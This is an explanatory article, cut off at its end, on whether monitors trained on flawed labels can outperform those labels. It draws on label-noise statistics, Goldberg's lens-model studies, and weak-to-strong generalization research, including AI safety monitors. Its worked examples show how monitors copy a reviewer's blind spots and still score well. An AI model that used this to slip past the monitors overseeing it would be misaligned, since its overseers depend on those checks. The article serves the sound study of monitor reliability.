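# Can a monitor trained on imperfect labels become more accurate than those labels?

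## What does it mean for a monitor to beat its labels?

A learned monitor is a model trained to flag, pass or score cases. Banks use such models to detect fraudulent payments, hospitals to diagnose disease, and AI developers to check whether another model's output is safe. A monitor's target is what its users want it to detect, such as whether a payment really was fraudulent. Developers often have no direct record of the target, so they train the monitor on labels, which are the recorded verdicts of a reference measure such as a human reviewer, a written rule, a test or another model. The reference measure makes mistakes, and training rewards the monitor for matching all the labels, including the wrong ones.

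A monitor beats its labels when, on new cases, it has a lower error against the target than the reference measure has. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), a paper on grading photographs of the eye for diabetic damage to the retina, showed that the accuracy of the labels does not set a ceiling on the accuracy of the monitor, contrary to what one might expect. Whether a monitor beats its labels depends much more on the kind of mistakes in the labels than on their number.

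### Why people train on flawed labels

Developers may train on imperfect labels because accurate ones are too expensive or too slow to obtain. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) points out that establishing every true class in a very large data set may be impractical and expensive, so developers use an imperfect algorithm or a crowd of paid workers, and even a large crowd's combined answer can be wrong. *Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples from image restoration where time is the constraint: a noise-free photograph requires a long exposure, and a complete MRI scan requires a subject who stays still.

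Sometimes no amount of money can buy reliable labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical AI model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code is safe to run, so their labels would be unreliable too.

Doctors' grades of retinal photographs show how unreliable expert labels can be. Guan and colleagues report that different doctors agreed on a photograph's grade 55.4% of the time, and that a doctor who graded the same photograph again later gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time. When a doctor gives one photograph two different grades, at least one is wrong, so the second figure implies that at least about 15% of the grades were wrong. The true share may be much higher, because this estimate misses cases where a doctor made the same mistake twice.

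### Random and systematic errors

Metrology, the science of measurement, distinguishes two kinds of error by how they behave when a measurement is repeated. The JCGM, the committee that maintains the field's international vocabulary, defines systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably, and random error as the component that varies unpredictably. The two add up to the whole error. IUPAC, the international chemists' union, has an entry for *systematic examination error* that extends systematic error to results that are categories instead of numbers. A reviewer's "pass" or "flag" is a result of this kind.

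A reviewer who clicks the wrong button makes a random error, and would probably label the same case correctly tomorrow. She makes a systematic error when she has a blind spot, such as a certain kind of forged invoice that she repeatedly takes for genuine. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) simulated both kinds of error in image classification. For random errors, the researchers replaced a correct label with a wrong one, choosing each wrong label with equal probability. For systematic errors, they gave all the mislabelled images of one class the same wrong label. They considered systematic errors less benign because they give the classifier a stronger and more directed misleading signal, and noted that such errors can arise where two classes are easy to confuse.

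The same mistake can be random or systematic, depending on who would do the relabelling. If one doctor labels every case, all her habits are systematic. If each case goes to a doctor drawn from a large pool, a habit that only one doctor has becomes a random error, because the next doctor would not repeat it. A misconception that most of the pool shares is still systematic. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) expect that, in practice, people who are not experts on a topic often share misconceptions about it.

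### What training converges to

Suppose that a large number of cases look identical to the monitor, and that the reviewer flags a share m of them (label 1) and passes the others (label 0). The monitor must give a single number z for all of them. If training penalises the squared difference between z and each label, the average penalty is

m(1 − z)² + (1 − m)z² = (z − m)² + m(1 − m).

The last term does not depend on z, so the penalty is lowest at z = m, the average label. Log loss, a common penalty for classifiers, is −log z for a flagged case and −log(1 − z) for a passed one, and its average is also lowest at z = m. With unlimited data, a model flexible enough to give every kind of input its own number can minimize the penalty separately for each input, so it converges to the average label for each one. *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer* (2022) states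 more generally that, for each input, a trained network approximates the output with the lowest expected loss given that input.

A numerical score used as a label can be written as t(x) + b(x) + ε, where t(x) is the true score of input x, b(x) is the systematic error on inputs of that kind, and ε is a random error that averages zero. Averaging removes the random error and leaves t(x) + b(x), so more labels from the same source will not reduce the systematic error. With a finite number of labels, some random error remains, but in Lehtinen and colleagues' analysis its variance is inversely proportional to the number of training samples.

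Their experiments support this. They trained one network to turn noisy photographs into clean ones and another to turn noisy photographs into other noisy versions of the same scene. The two scored 31.63 and 31.61 decibels on a standard measure of image fidelity. The equivalence failed when the corruption did not average out. When strings of coloured text were scattered over the pictures, training on squared error pulled the restored pixels towards the text's average colour, a medium grey. Training on absolute error worked because the median minimises that error, and most pixels had kept their original colour.

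Yes-or-no labels resemble the text-covered pictures. Random errors can only lower the average label of a true violation and can only raise that of an acceptable case. If the reviewer errs one time in ten, the averages are 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. Flagging a case whenever its estimated average exceeds one half removes this distortion. Cannings and colleagues showed that if errors are equally likely on every case and the error rate is below one half, the best classifier for the flawed labels is also the best classifier for the truth. When error rates differ between kinds of case, and the input determines the right answer, their more general condition is that the reviewer must be right more often than wrong on each kind.

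The gain requires the threshold. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model trained with log loss to fit the average of several experts, each equally likely to label any given input. The model can do better than the best expert if it always gives its most probable answer, but never if it samples answers at random from the probabilities it has learned.

### A reviewer with a blind spot

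Suppose a reviewer checks messages for policy violations. One type of violation makes up 4% of all messages, and she always approves it. On the other 96%, she errs at random 10% of the time. Her error rate is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10 = 0.136, or 13.6%. Suppose also that other violations make up 6% of messages and acceptable messages make up 90%. The last two columns give errors as a share of all messages.

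| Kind of message | Share | Average label | Reviewer's errors | Monitor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation in the blind spot | 4% | 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Other violation | 6% | 0.9 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Acceptable | 90% | 0.1 | 9.0% | 0% |
| All | 100% | | 13.6% | 4.0% |

A perfectly fitted monitor with a threshold of one half is wrong on 4% of messages, less than a third of the reviewer's error rate, so it beats its labels. Almost all of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. The monitor still passes every violation of the type that the reviewer passes, and its miss rate across all violations is only modestly lower, at 40% compared with her 46%.

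A threshold can even make a blind spot worse. If the reviewer had missed that type six times in ten, its average label would be 0.4. That is still below one half, so the monitor would pass all of it, including the four in ten that she caught.

Testing the monitor against the reviewer's own verdicts on fresh messages would not reveal the problem either. She and the monitor disagree on 9.6% of messages, and the monitor is right on all of them. On the blind spot, they agree and are both wrong. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) warns more generally that when one mechanism has labelled all of the data, high accuracy on a held-out part may only mean that the model has fitted the systematic errors well.

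### Three standards of success

The reviewer's monitor had one source of labels. Many monitors have several, which may include smaller models, hand-written rules, language models acting as judges, and human experts. "Better than the labels" is then ambiguous. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) distinguishes three things a monitor could be better than: the combined labels used for training, the best single source, and the same model trained on true labels. Beating one does not imply beating another. Zhang and colleagues define "transcendence" by comparison with the best single source.

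A monitor can be more accurate than its training labels but less accurate than the best source of those labels. Suppose a more careful colleague joins the reviewer above, and a coin toss decides which of them labels each message. The colleague has no blind spots and is wrong at random on 3% of messages. The labels are then wrong on 8.3% of messages, the mean of the reviewer's 13.6% and the colleague's 3%. On the blind-spot type, the colleague flags 97% of messages and the reviewer flags none, so the average label is 0.485, just below the threshold, and the monitor still passes messages of that type. The monitor's error rate is 4%, which is about half that of its labels but higher than the colleague's 3%.

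Conversely, a monitor can be more accurate than every reviewer but less accurate than its labels. If three reviewers each err independently on 10% of cases, their majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. A monitor trained on those votes might be wrong on 5%.

Matching a model trained on true labels is another, separate standard. The monitor with the single reviewer fails it, because unlimited true labels would have brought its error to zero. A monitor too simple for its task might be wrong on 6% of cases even after training on true labels. If it is also wrong on 6% after training on labels that are wrong on 5%, it meets this standard but is less accurate than its labels.

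Li and Cai give the exact conditions under which a model beats its labels, for squared error and a simple class of linear models. Their label errors are fixed functions of the input, so all of them are systematic. The label error splits into a part the model can represent, I (inherited), and a remainder, F (filtered out). The labels then have error I + F, and the trained model has error A + I, where A is the error it would have even with true labels. The model beats its labels when F is greater than A, beats the best single source when A + I is below that source's error, and matches the clean-label model only when I is zero. In one of their examples, the labels have an average squared error of 5, with components of 4 and 1, and A is 2. The model's error is 3 if it filters out the larger component and 6 if it inherits it. The labels are equally accurate in both cases, so a developer cannot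 tell from label accuracy alone whether the monitor will improve on them. A fully flexible model filters out nothing, so under squared error it copies every systematic error in its labels.

### Performance gap recovered

In experiments where one model supplies the labels (the supervisor) and another learns from them (the student), researchers often express success as a single fraction. Burns and colleagues, who studied weak supervisors and stronger students, defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

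PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

All three terms are scores measured against the true labels, and the ceiling is the score the student model gets when trained on those labels. If the supervisor is right on 60% of cases, the student on 75% and the ceiling model on 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it matched the ceiling. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

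PGR doesn't show the size of the gap. It is 0.5 when the labels, student and ceiling model score 90%, 91% and 92%, and also when they score 50%, 70% and 90%, although the student gains one percentage point in the first case and twenty in the second. PGR also doesn't show which errors remain. The message reviewer is right on 86.4% of cases, her monitor on 96% and a perfect ceiling model on 100%. The monitor's PGR is therefore 9.6/13.6, or about 0.71, even though it catches none of the violations in the blind spot.

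Computing a PGR requires true labels, both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. Burns and colleagues had such labels for their experiments and withheld them from the student. They note that no such labels will exist for tasks that people cannot evaluate.

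## When does imitation remove a judge's random errors?

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, observed that a clinician "has his days", when boredom, fatigue and distraction lead him to judge identical cases differently, and that this inconsistency can only lower his accuracy. A formula fitted to his judgements always gives the same answer to the same case, so Goldberg asked whether it would be more accurate than the clinician. Here the clinician is the reference measure, his judgements are the labels, and the formula is the monitor.

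Goldberg reanalysed data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven American hospitals and clinics. The 861 patients all had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl gave 29 clinical psychologists each patient's scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and they rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg used linear regression to find the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best matched that psychologist's ratings. He used the diagnoses only afterwards, to measure the accuracy of the psychologists and their models.

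Goldberg measured accuracy by validity, the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. The average psychologist had a validity of 0.28, and the average model had 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models were more valid than the psychologists they imitated. The gain also held on new patients. When Goldberg fitted each model to about 123 patients and tested it on the other 738, the model was more valid than the psychologist in 79% of comparisons.

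### The lens model equation

Goldberg derived the conditions for such a gain from the lens model equation, which Kenneth Hammond and colleagues had published in 1964. It splits a judge's validity into parts by comparing two linear regressions on the same cues, meaning the pieces of information available about each case. One regression predicts the truth and the other predicts the judge:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²).

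- r is the judge's validity.
- Re is the correlation between the truth and the best linear prediction of it from the cues. It measures how predictable the truth is.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the linear model of the judge. It measures how closely a weighted sum can reproduce the judge.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high if the judge weights the cues roughly as the truth requires.
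- C is the correlation between the parts of the truth and of the ratings that the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge notices something true that a weighted sum misses, such as a telling combination of two scores.

A model of the judge reproduces its own predictions perfectly, so its Rs is 1 and the second term disappears. Its validity is G·Re. Subtracting the judge's validity gives Goldberg's condition:

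model − judge = G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²).

The first term is the gain from consistency, and the second is the loss from discarding valid nonlinear judgement. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, 1 − Rs was 0.23 and C was 0.08, and the two square roots were 0.89 and 0.64. The gain is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.072, and the loss is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046. The difference of 0.026, calculated from rounded inputs, is close to the 0.028 that Goldberg reports.

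The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever causes a judge to depart from his model. This makes 1 − Rs an imperfect measure of random error. For example, a psychologist who always overreacts to one unusual combination of scores has a lower Rs, even though this error is consistent rather than random. The linear model removes it along with the random errors because a weighted sum cannot express it. This is the kind of filtering in Li and Cai's analysis, which is different from averaging out random errors.

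C also covers information that the judge had and the model lacked. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers and found that C averaged 0.03 when researchers gave the judges the cues, and 0.13 when the judges had to work out the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that judges in the second group used information that the researchers had left out of their models. A monitor that gets less information than its reviewer can lose accuracy for the same reason, even if it averages away all of the reviewer's random errors.

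### When the labels are already averages

Goldberg also averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient to form a composite judge. The composite's validity was 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist. A model fitted to the composite had a validity of 0.33, so this time imitation slightly reduced validity.

The reversal follows from the terms of the equation. Averaging had cancelled most of the random errors before Goldberg fitted the model, so 1 − Rs fell from 0.23 to 0.11 and the model had less inconsistency to remove. C rose from 0.08 to 0.13, presumably because valid non-linear judgements that the psychologists shared stood out more clearly with less noise. The model loses those judgements. With the composite's values, it gains about 0.036 from consistency and loses about 0.052 from leaving them out.

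The composite also beat the typical psychologist's model, with a validity of 0.35 against 0.31. A model of one psychologist reproduces his personal preferences among the 11 scores, whereas averaging over 29 people cancels preferences that only a few of them have. However, the composite requires all 29 to rate every new patient. Where experts' time is scarce, Goldberg suggested replacing them with the model of the composite, whose validity is 0.02 lower than the composite's but still higher than a typical psychologist's.

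A smaller panel leaves more random error for a model to remove. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a study of admissions to a psychology doctorate in which the median applicant had five raters and the model was more accurate than the raters' average.

### How often models beat their judges

Psychologists call replacing a judge with a model of that judge "judgmental bootstrapping". Armstrong found 11 published comparisons of such models with experts, in psychology, education, personnel selection, marketing and finance. The models were more accurate than the experts in eight, less accurate in one, and tied in two. In one of the clearest cases, 98 graduate students predicted other students' first-year grades, and each of the 98 models was more accurate than the student it imitated.

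The count slightly overstates the models' success, because in five of the 11 studies the researchers tested the models on the same cases they had used to fit them. A model is usually somewhat less accurate on fresh cases. Reviewers also disagree about a study of managers who predicted the success of insurance salesmen. Armstrong counts it as a tie, with a negligible gain for the models, while Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, report a loss of 0.08 in correlation.

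Larger reviews nevertheless reach the same general result. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean validity of 0.64 for the judges' models and 0.55 for the judges. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined evidence across studies with assumptions about how judges behave, and concluded that the method improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Results vary widely between studies. In one study that Kaufmann and Wittmann reviewed, clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from inkblot test results, and their models did worse than they did by 0.14 to 0.19. Kaufmann and Wittmann also found larger gains when researchers checked predictions against objective outcomes instead of test scores or another person's opinion, and no clear difference between experts and novices.

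Sometimes the model fails because it has the wrong form. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to judge from financial ratios which of 60 companies would go bankrupt, and only 23% of the models were more accurate than the officers they imitated. Some of the ratios had extremely skewed distributions, which a weighted sum handles badly. Goldberg transformed the ratios and refitted the models using the same verdicts and outcomes, and 72% were then more accurate than their officers. Libby's officers also had less random error to remove than many judges. When he showed them ten of the companies a second time, they repeated 89% of their verdicts.

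### Consistent judges of corn

Judges can be consistent and agree with one another but still be inaccurate. Armstrong recounts a 1917 study in which Hughes asked experts to rate 500 ears of corn to predict crop size. The experts agreed substantially with one another. Hughes's model of a typical expert followed their ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The model also showed that the experts gave too much weight to ear length.

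Hughes did not report the experts' own accuracy, so his study cannot show whether the model was more or less accurate than they were. Other evidence from the same year suggests that their accuracy was low. Love and Wentz (1917), in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, found that an ear's length, weight and number of kernel rows were too weakly related to yield to help in choosing seed. They concluded that a judge at a corn show cannot pick out high-yielding ears by their appearance.

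In the lens model equation, judges like these have a high Rs and a low G. The gain from consistency is G·Re·(1 − Rs), so it shrinks towards zero with G, however much random error the model removes. If G is negative, consistency lowers accuracy. Armstrong gives the example of academic reviewers who are biased against surprising findings. Researchers with such findings are better off if the reviewers are unreliable, because some of their papers will then be accepted.

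The one loss in Armstrong's count may be a mild case of this. Interviewers for the Israeli military rated how likely conscripts were to succeed, and favoured those who seemed independent. The researchers measured success by the absence of disciplinary offences such as desertion, which one would not expect independence to prevent. The models applied the preference without exception, and their predictions correlated 0.216 with the outcome, compared with 0.230 for the interviewers' ratings.

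### Random weights

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, had explained the success of these models much as Goldberg did. In his account, a judge applies valid principles poorly, and the model extracts the principles. This works as long as the judge's lapses are unrelated to the variables he is considering. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes replaced the judges' weights with random ones, a test he had previously thought too absurd to run.

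Dawes first scaled each variable so that a higher value was expected to mean a higher outcome. His assistant then drew a random number from a normal distribution for each variable and used its absolute value as the weight. They built 10,000 such models for each data set. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) later published the comparison below. The figures are average correlations with the truth, and the last column shows the results when every variable has the same weight.

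| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Assigned values of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

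Models with random weights beat the judges in four of the five data sets and tied them in the fifth. They also beat the models of the judges in three of the data sets. Dawes wrote that his earlier explanation had been wrong.

Random weights do so well because weighted sums are not very sensitive to their weights, provided that every weight has the right sign. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. The correlation is higher if X and Y tend to rise together, as test scores and grades usually do. In the lens model equation, almost any weights with the right signs therefore give a fairly high G.

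Dawes's result bears on only one part of Goldberg's explanation. As Dawes pointed out in 1979, comparing a model of a judge with a model that has random weights tests whether the judge's weights are better than arbitrary ones. It doesn't test whether consistency helps, because both models are equally consistent. In most of his data sets, the judge's weights were no better. They did help in the ellipse experiment, whose subjects had practised for 11 days and seen the right answer after every attempt.

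The comparison between judges and random weights doesn't show whether the judges did worse because they were inconsistent or because they consistently followed poor nonlinear rules. Goldberg's composite is better evidence that inconsistency matters, because averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments raised validity from 0.28 to 0.35 without any linear formula. It isn't conclusive, though, because averaging also cancels habits particular to each psychologist.

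Random weights work only if someone knows whether each variable should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes's researchers supplied that knowledge when they scaled the variables. A monitor that reads free text has no short list of variables with known directions, so it has to learn the directions from its labels, which makes label quality matter much more.

### How many labels it takes

A fitted model removes random errors only if it has enough labels, and linear regression has an exact formula for this. In *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) describe each case by a vector x of d numerical features, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The true score of a case is xᵀβ, where β is the vector of correct weights. The reference measure instead gives xᵀ(β + δ) + ξ, where δ is the systematic error in its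 weights and ξ is a random error with mean zero and variance τ², independent from case to case.

If a monitor learns from n labels by ordinary least squares, and n is greater than d + 1, the average squared difference between its score and the true score of a new case is

excess error = δᵀΣδ + τ²d/(n − d − 1).

To see why, let X be the table of n training cases, with one row per case, and let ξ now stand for the list of their random errors. Least squares gives weights that differ from β by δ + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀξ. The first part adds xᵀδ to each score, and the average square of xᵀδ is δᵀΣδ. The second part averages zero, so the average squares of the two parts' contributions to the score add. The second part's average square is τ² times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of Σ(XᵀX)⁻¹. For normally distributed features, (XᵀX)⁻¹ averages Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1), so the trace averages d/(n − d − 1).

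Suppose that there are 10 features, that δᵀΣδ is 0.05 and that τ² is 1. The labels' own average squared error is 0.05 + 1 = 1.05. The monitor's depends on the number of labels:

| Labels | Error from the systematic part | Error from the random part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.05 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 111 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 611 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| 10,011 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.051 |

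With 611 labels, the monitor's error is about one sixteenth of the labels' error. Another 9,400 labels remove most of the remaining random part but do not reduce the 0.05. With only 15 labels, the monitor is much worse than the labels because it has fitted their random errors. By the formula, the monitor is more accurate than its labels when d/(n − d − 1) is less than 1, so n must exceed 2d + 1. This threshold does not depend on the size of the random or systematic errors.

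Goldberg's results on small samples fit the pattern, although he measured correlation rather than squared error. With 11 features, the formula's break-even point is 23 cases. At the clinic where the psychologists were most accurate, he fitted models to 66 patients, and 97% of the models beat the psychologists they imitated on the remaining patients. With 33 patients, only 62% did.

The formula assumes that the true score is linear in the features and that the features are normally distributed. Sudjianto and Burakov tested violations of the second assumption by simulating a regression with five features and unbiased labels. When extreme feature values were more common than in a normal distribution, the actual error was 35% higher than the formula predicted with 12 cases and 7% higher with 95.

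By the same calculation, a biased reviewer's labels can produce a better monitor than recorded outcomes do. Suppose that the developer could train on outcomes that have no systematic error but have a random variance of 2. Even accurate records can vary this much, because luck affects outcomes. With the other numbers as before, the reviewer's labels produce the better monitor up to 211 cases, because with few cases the random errors in the outcomes add more to the monitor's error than the reviewer's bias does. Beyond 211 cases, the outcomes produce the better monitor.

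Imitation cannot remove random errors if the supervisor makes none. Sudjianto and Burakov tested this on American consumers' credit card complaints to a federal regulator. The supervisor was a logistic regression that estimated the probability that a complaint would end in a payment to the customer. It always gives the same complaint the same probability. The student, a small language model, learned from the supervisor's probabilities for 64,000 complaints. Errors were weighted so that missing a complaint that ended in payment counted more than a needless review. The supervisor's weighted error total was 90.0 per 1,000 complaints and the student's was 89.6, a difference well within chance. The student's probabilities were slightly more accurate by squared error, so it did not copy the supervisor perfectly. A second student, which learned from the actual outcomes, had a weighted total of 82.7.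 Each student was trained only once.

### Yes-or-no labels with one-sided errors

The regression formula requires random errors to average zero, but errors in yes-or-no labels generally don't. A threshold of one half removes the resulting distortion if the reviewer is equally likely to err on violations and on acceptable cases, but she may be much more likely to make random errors on violations.

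Let p be the true probability that a case is a violation, given everything the monitor can see. Let a be the share of violations that the reviewer passes and b the share of acceptable cases that she flags, and suppose that these rates are the same for all violations and all acceptable cases. Researchers call this class-dependent label noise. As a well-fitted monitor converges to the average label, its output for the case is

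m = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p.

If a + b is less than 1, m rises in a straight line with p. The monitor therefore ranks cases in the right order, and a measure that looks only at the ranking will show no damage. The damage appears when the monitor turns its output into a verdict. If it flags a case whenever m is above one half, it flags only when

p > (½ − b)/(1 − a − b).

If a and b are equal, the right-hand side is one half. It rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, if the reviewer overlooks 40% of violations and never raises a false alarm. The monitor then passes every case whose probability of violation is between 0.5 and 0.83, even though each is more likely than not to be a violation.

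This can make the monitor much worse than its labels. Suppose that 1,000 messages look the same to the monitor and that 800 of them are violations. The reviewer, who can tell them apart, flags 480 of the violations and passes everything else, so she is wrong on 32% of the messages. The average label is 0.48, which is below one half, so the monitor passes all 1,000 messages and is wrong on 80%. Flagging them all would have made it wrong on only 20%. The problem doesn't arise if the monitor's inputs determine the right answer, because p is then 0 or 1 and a violation's average label is 0.6, which is above one half.

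*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives two corrections for developers who know a and b. The simpler one moves the threshold to (1 + b − a)/2, the average label when the true probability is one half. In the example this is 0.3, and a monitor that flags everything above 0.3 would flag all 1,000 messages. Developers can build the same change into training by setting a penalty of 0.7 for passing a case that the judge flagged and 0.3 for flagging a case that the judge passed.

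The other correction changes the training penalty itself. Let L1 be the penalty that the monitor's output would earn if the true answer were "violation", and L0 the penalty if it were "acceptable". The developer replaces the usual penalties with

- for a flagged case: [(1 − b)L1 − aL0]/(1 − a − b);
- for a passed case: [(1 − a)L0 − bL1]/(1 − a − b).

In the example, the penalty is (L1 − 0.4L0)/0.6 for a flagged case and L0 for a passed case. The reviewer flags 60% of true violations and passes 40%, so the average penalty for a true violation is 0.6 × (L1 − 0.4L0)/0.6 + 0.4L0 = L1, the same as with correct labels. The same holds for acceptable cases, so training on enough flawed labels gives the same result as training on true ones.

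The correction requires more labels because dividing by 1 − a − b magnifies the random variation in the penalties. The developer needs far more when a + b is close to 1, since each label then carries almost no information. The developer also needs good estimates of a and b, which usually means checking some labels against the truth. If the developer believes that the reviewer overlooks 40% of violations when she really overlooks 20%, a threshold of 0.3 on the average label corresponds to a true probability of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The monitor will then flag many cases that are probably acceptable.

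A single pair of rates also can't describe a reviewer who misses some kinds of violation more often than others. Suppose the message reviewer described earlier had missed her difficult type only six times in ten. The average label for that type would have been 0.4, compared with 0.1 for acceptable messages, so a threshold between the two would have caught it without a false alarm. But she missed it every time, so its average label was 0, and any threshold low enough to catch it would also have flagged every acceptable message.

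## When can a model correct systematic errors instead of copying them?

Neither averaging nor changing the threshold fixed the message reviewer's blind spot, because she labelled every message of that type wrongly. A monitor that learns the average label for each kind of message will copy her error, so it can only correct the error if something stops it from fitting those labels. Theorists have studied three such obstacles: the monitor may be unable to represent the error, correct labels on similar cases may outweigh the wrong ones, or training may end before the monitor has learned the error.

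Most of this work concerns a student model that learns from a fixed supervisor model, whose errors are all systematic.

### Errors the student cannot represent

Suppose the monitor could not distinguish the reviewer's blind-spot type from other violations. If the blind-spot type made up 4% of messages, with an average label of 0, and other violations made up 6%, with an average label of 0.9, the average over all violations would be 0.54. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would then flag every violation, including the type the reviewer always passes. This depends on the proportions, because if each group made up 5% of messages, the average would be 0.45 and the monitor would flag no violations.

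For squared error, a short derivation gives the exact gain. Suppose the student can output any weighted sum of a fixed set of features, and that it has unlimited labels. Let t be the true score and t + b the supervisor's label, where b is a fixed function of the input. Split t and b each into the weighted sum that fits it best and a remainder:

t = t₁ + t₂ and b = b₁ + b₂.

The product of a remainder and any weighted sum of the features averages zero, since otherwise a different weighted sum would have fitted better. The best fit to t + b is t₁ + b₁, so this is what the student outputs, and its error is

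(t₁ + b₁) − (t₁ + t₂) = b₁ − t₂.

Since b₁ is a weighted sum and t₂ is a remainder, their product averages zero and their average squares add. Let A, I and F be the average squares of t₂, b₁ and b₂. Then

- student error = A + I;
- label error = I + F;
- gain = label error − student error = F − A.

This gives the formulas of Li and Cai described earlier, in which the student inherits I and filters out F, and its error cannot fall below A. For example, a monitor that never sees who sent a message cannot copy a reviewer's prejudice against certain senders, so that prejudice contributes to F. The monitor also cannot use the sender's identity where it is relevant, which contributes to A. If the monitor can infer the sender from the text, it copies part of the prejudice, and that part moves from F to I.

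Li and Cai's example, in which labels with an average error of 5 give a student error of 3 or 6, can be written with two independent features, u and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Let the true score be 3u + √2·v, and suppose that the student can output only multiples of u. With true labels it outputs 3u, so the floor is 2. The example compares two pairs of supervisors:

| Supervisor's error | Average square | Student's error | Gain |
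|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1: √8·v | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Pair 1: √2·u | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| **Average of pair 1** | **5** | **3** | **2** |
| Pair 2: √8·u | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Pair 2: √2·v | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average of pair 2** | **5** | **6** | **−1** |

In pair 1, the less accurate supervisor produces the better student. That supervisor's error is four times as large as the other's, but it lies entirely in a feature the student cannot use.

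Choosing the most accurate supervisor can therefore be a mistake. Li and Cai simulated groups of supervisors and found that the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread equally in all directions, and 0.34 when they were concentrated in some. All of their experiments are synthetic, so whether real supervisors differ this much is an open question.

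### Misfit and gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, linked the gain to a quantity that a developer can compute without true labels. They call it the misfit, and it is the average squared difference between the trained student's outputs and the supervisor's labels. Their theorem makes two assumptions about the functions that the student can learn. The set must contain the truth, and it must be convex, which means that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. If the student is the function in the set closest to the labels, then

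student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit.

With a supervisor error of 5 and a misfit of 4, for instance, the student's error is at most 1.

The proof treats the truth, the labels and the student as the corners of a triangle, with squared distances as errors. The side from the student to the truth lies inside the convex set. The angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise moving a little way along that side would bring the student closer to the labels, and the student is already the closest point in the set to them. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

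If the student can output any weighted sum of its features and the floor is zero, the misfit equals F and the inequality becomes an equality. Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit in experiments on synthetic and real data. They conclude, counterintuitively, that developers might look for supervisors whose labels the student fits badly.

A large misfit is a good sign only if the student can come close to the truth, which it cannot do in the two-feature example. If the labels are perfect, the student outputs 3u, the misfit is 2, and the student is worse than its labels by 2. If the labels are instead 3u − √2·v, an error of −√8·v, the student's output and the misfit are unchanged, but the student is better than its labels by 6. Nobody could tell the two cases apart without true labels.

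Charikar and colleagues' second theorem allows for this problem. If the best function available to the student has error ε, their bound on the student's error grows by a term of order √ε. Training on n labels instead of an unlimited number adds terms of order n^(−1/4), so halving those terms takes 16 times as many labels.

In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to a wider family of training penalties, including cross-entropy (log loss). They also dropped the assumption, often false in practice, that the student's set of functions is convex. For classification, they analysed weighted averages of k student models and found a similar relation, with an extra error term that vanishes as k grows.

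### Wrong labels with correct neighbours

A student may not learn an error, even one it can represent, if fitting the wrong labels would make it disagree with many correct ones. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies students that usually give similar inputs the same answer.

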